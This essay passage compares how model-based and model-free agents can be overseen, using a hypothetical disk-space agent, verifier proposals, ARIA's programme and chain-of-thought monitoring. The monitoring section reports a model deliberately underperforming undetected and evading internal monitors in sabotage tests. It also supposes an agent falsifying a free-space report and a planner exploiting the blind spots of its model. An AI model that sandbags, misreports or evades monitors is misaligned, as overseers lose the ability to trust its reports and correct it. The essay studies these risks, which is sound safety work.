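Suppose a version of the disk-space agent works this way and has to free 40 gigabytes. It loses 1 point for each gigabyte short of that target and receives a guardrail penalty for each backup it destroys. For simplicity, only the final state affects the score.

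| Plan | Gigabytes missing | Backups lost | Cost at 5 points per backup | Cost at 10 points per backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete two old backups | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Compress the logs | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

At 5 points per backup, the agent deletes the backups. If the developer changes the 5 to a 10, the agent compresses the logs instead at its next decision. The agent trained with GRPO contains no such number. Its developers could change its reward and retrain it, or add a sentence to its instructions, but they would then have to test whether its behaviour had changed as intended.

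The guardrail works only if the model predicts the loss. If the model treats the old backups as duplicates, it predicts no loss, and the agent deletes them however heavily the guardrail weights losses. MuZero's learned models were least accurate about actions that the agent seldom took, and a guardrail has to cover many such actions.

Search makes this problem worse. Suppose the planner considers 100 destructive plans that would score very well without the guardrail, and the model has an independent 1% chance of missing the damage in each. The chance that at least one looks safe is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 500 such plans, it is about 99%. The planner will tend to choose a plan whose damage the model missed, because that plan scores better than the safe ones. A model that is accurate on average can therefore be a poor safeguard when the planner searches widely.

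### Byrnes's reply to LeCun

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who specialises in model-based reinforcement learning, argues that LeCun's design leaves unsolved the hard technical problem of specifying the *intrinsic cost*. This is the fixed part of the cost module, and it plays a role somewhat like innate drives in people. LeCun hopes that it can make an agent kind and controllable.

Developers could train a network on labelled examples to recognise when people are doing well, then make the agent seek situations that the network scores highly. Byrnes imagines such an agent strapping people to beds and giving them endless morphine and heroin, so that in their delirium they keep thanking it. The network might score this scene highly even if the agent's model were perfect and its plan fully readable. Byrnes adds that the agent wouldn't necessarily pursue this outcome.

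In the discussion of Byrnes's criticism, one participant pointed out that the intrinsic cost would probably receive the world model's internal variables instead of raw images. People would then have to label states they couldn't easily read, such as the model's representation of somebody who is physically comfortable but distressed. A later commenter suggested training other networks to translate these states into text, and slowing the model's learning so that people could keep up with the changes. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* collects replies to the criticism and suggests changes to the architecture that might address it.

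Byrnes sees an advantage in separate components even if the world model and the value function are both unreadable. Engineers would still know where each is stored, what it does and how it learns, which allows interventions that a single undivided network does not. Another participant doubted that the components would keep to their assigned roles, since the parts that choose and evaluate actions might learn world models of their own. Correcting the designated world model would then leave the others unchanged.

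### Verifying plans against a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose putting the check outside the agent. Their design combines a world model, a *safety specification* that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. Without a world model, the verifier could check only the text of a command, and a command to delete a directory looks the same whether or not the directory holds the only copy of the user's files.

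The AI that proposes the commands doesn't have to be interpretable. The disk-space agent could send its commands to a verifier with a model of the file system, and the harness would run only those that passed. This combination is model-based under the explicit-model definition, because a model's predictions help determine which commands run. But the model belongs to the overseers, and the verifier's guarantee would be the same whether the network proposing the commands planned or relied on habits.

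Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable policy. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Similarly, a manual can explain what deletion and compression do to files, but writing down everything a good administrator knows would be much harder. They regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

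Any such guarantee is relative to the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 98% over 20 commands but only 37% over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period at a time. They also want monitors that detect when observations contradict the model, and a backup system that can take over. Switching the AI off may be unsafe if it is driving a car, for instance, but the disk-space agent could usually stop and ask the user.

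One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would be evidence that accurate models are possible. This second reply is weaker, because the proposal needs a model that overseers can trust, and the accurate model might exist only in the weights of the AI they want to check.

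Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may be harder to read, particularly models of people. They suggest listing several things a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. For example, if the model can't predict whether the user will build the software tomorrow, the verifier can check that the plan is safe either way.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, just above having no model, while causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. MuZero's dynamics function resembles the black-box simulator, since an engineer can call it but its states are unlabelled numbers. If data backups never affected the agent's reward, for example, the hidden state might not record whether they exist,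 and nobody could then use it to write a constraint about them. In an essay, Vendrov expects explicit planning to make agents much easier to interpret, but only if people can understand the model's hidden states.

The specification can fail too. People often replace a vague notion such as harm with a measurable proxy, and a strong planner may satisfy the proxy while causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues limit how hard the planner optimizes the proxy by requiring specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, such as "at least 20% of the disk is free." An agent told to free as much space as possible could instead keep improving its result by deleting more files.

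### The verification programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme based on this proposal. Dalrymple originally directed the programme. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate useful AI with mathematical guarantees and build agreement that powerful systems should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. His successor, Ammann, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme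 now focuses first on cybersecurity.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects will receive £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but existing projects will finish.

The new focus suits the method because a program's behaviour is much easier to define mathematically than that of a city or a company. But it provides less evidence about the original idea of a gatekeeper for general-purpose agents. Ammann also notes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people still have to audit carefully.

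### Extracting a model from a capable agent

An agent with only an implicit world model doesn't offer these benefits directly, because it has no component that an overseer can give a plan to. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from the agent's choices, using the theorem that its policy must encode one if it succeeds at enough long-term goals. People could then get models of environments they don't know how to model themselves. The theorem guarantees a more accurate model for more capable agents, which most need checking.

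Their experiment didn't show that the extraction method works on a network produced by model-free training, because the agents in it were already model-based. Each one learned an explicit transition model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and chose the best action according to that model. The test was fair, since the extraction algorithm received only the agents' choices, but it recovered a model that the researchers had deliberately built into each agent.

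The results also show that extraction can't make up for what an agent hasn't learned. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.160 with goals of depth 20 and still 0.155 at depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, it fell to 0.031 by depth 200 and then stopped falling. An overseer who used the extracted model to check the agent's plans would share the agent's mistakes.

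The number of questions is a more practical obstacle. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With its precision setting at 50, the algorithm needs up to 51 questions about each combination, or about 100,000 in total. A server described by thirty yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion possible states. A practical method would have to be limited to questions about a few relevant features, such as whether a backup exists, and somebody would have to choose those features.

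A language-model agent would also have to treat the questions as real goals. The questions are strange tasks, such as choosing between two long series of repeated commands, and the agent might handle them worse than ordinary work. Richens and colleagues note that their method can underestimate the knowledge of an agent that plans badly, in which case probes of its activations may reveal more. However, the method does not need access to the weights, and its output describes states that the overseer has already named, so it should be easier to read than MuZero's hidden states.

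An overseer could instead ask the language model what a command would do. The answer would be a readable prediction, but it may not be the one that influences the agent's choices.

### Monitoring reasoning text

Reasoning text can reveal a plan even when the agent has no separate model. If the disk-space agent writes that it will falsify the free-space report, a monitor can stop the agent before it issues the command. Several OpenAI researchers co-authored a mid-2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI has said that the monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour in their models.

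In a separate study, OpenAI used 13 evaluations to measure how well monitors could predict behaviour from reasoning text. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, reading the reasoning worked substantially better than watching actions alone, and longer reasoning generally helped. OpenAI described current reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI published with Astra's release on 3 September. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning text and better at controlling what it wrote there. Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Astra's system card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the fall in monitorability "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

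In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The results show that the monitors can miss misbehaviour, but they don't show that Astra misbehaves often in normal use.

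OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. However, if the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, lower monitorability could account for part of the improvement. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading reasoning text.

The cause of the decrease is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped transformers*, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, letting the network compute more before it produces the next token. Forkast links this design to less readable reasoning. The safety experts in Fortune's report worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher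 who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

A network can use loops to plan without writing anything. The Sokoban agent improved its plans through repeated passes before it moved, and researchers could see this only by decoding its activations. Looped layers don't show that Astra plans this way, but they make it riskier to assume that any plan Astra makes will appear in its text.

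Reasoning text gives people weaker access to an agent's plans than an inspectable planner does, because it can omit a step that the agent later takes. When a harness checks a list of commands and then runs exactly that list, the agent can't leave a command out of the version that people see. Reasoning text can still be very useful, since many plans appear there, but a transcript without a harmful plan is limited evidence that the agent has none.

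### Why "safer" and "more dangerous" can both be true

Arguments that model-based agents are safer usually depend on people having access to the agent's predictions, plans and objectives. Systems that meet some definition of "model-based" vary widely in how much of this access they provide.

| System | Separate model to query | Plan visible before action | Objective or constraint open to direct editing |
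|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's proposed planner | Yes | Yes, but the predicted states may be unreadable | Yes |
| Any agent behind a verifier | Yes, the overseers' model | The proposed action is visible | Yes, in the specification |
| MuZero | Yes, with unreadable states | Moves are visible, predicted states are not | Not easily; its values are learned |
| Sokoban network | No | Only through its activations | No |
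| Disk-space agent | No | Sometimes, in its reasoning text | Only through its instructions |

The claim that model-based agents are more dangerous usually concerns how well an agent predicts consequences and what it uses the predictions for. The Sokoban network plans, but overseers have almost no direct access to its planning. An agent with an explicit, readable model, by contrast, may predict badly or plan only harmless deliveries. Even a good means of control can increase the danger if someone misuses it, since anyone who can raise the penalty for destroying backups can also set it to zero.

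People who favour explicit models often compare two agents of equal ability, one of which can be inspected, while people who fear planners often compare an agent that can work out new strategies with one that can't. Adding a readable model to the disk-space agent could therefore make it easier to oversee but also, if the agent used the model to find better plans, more capable of harm.
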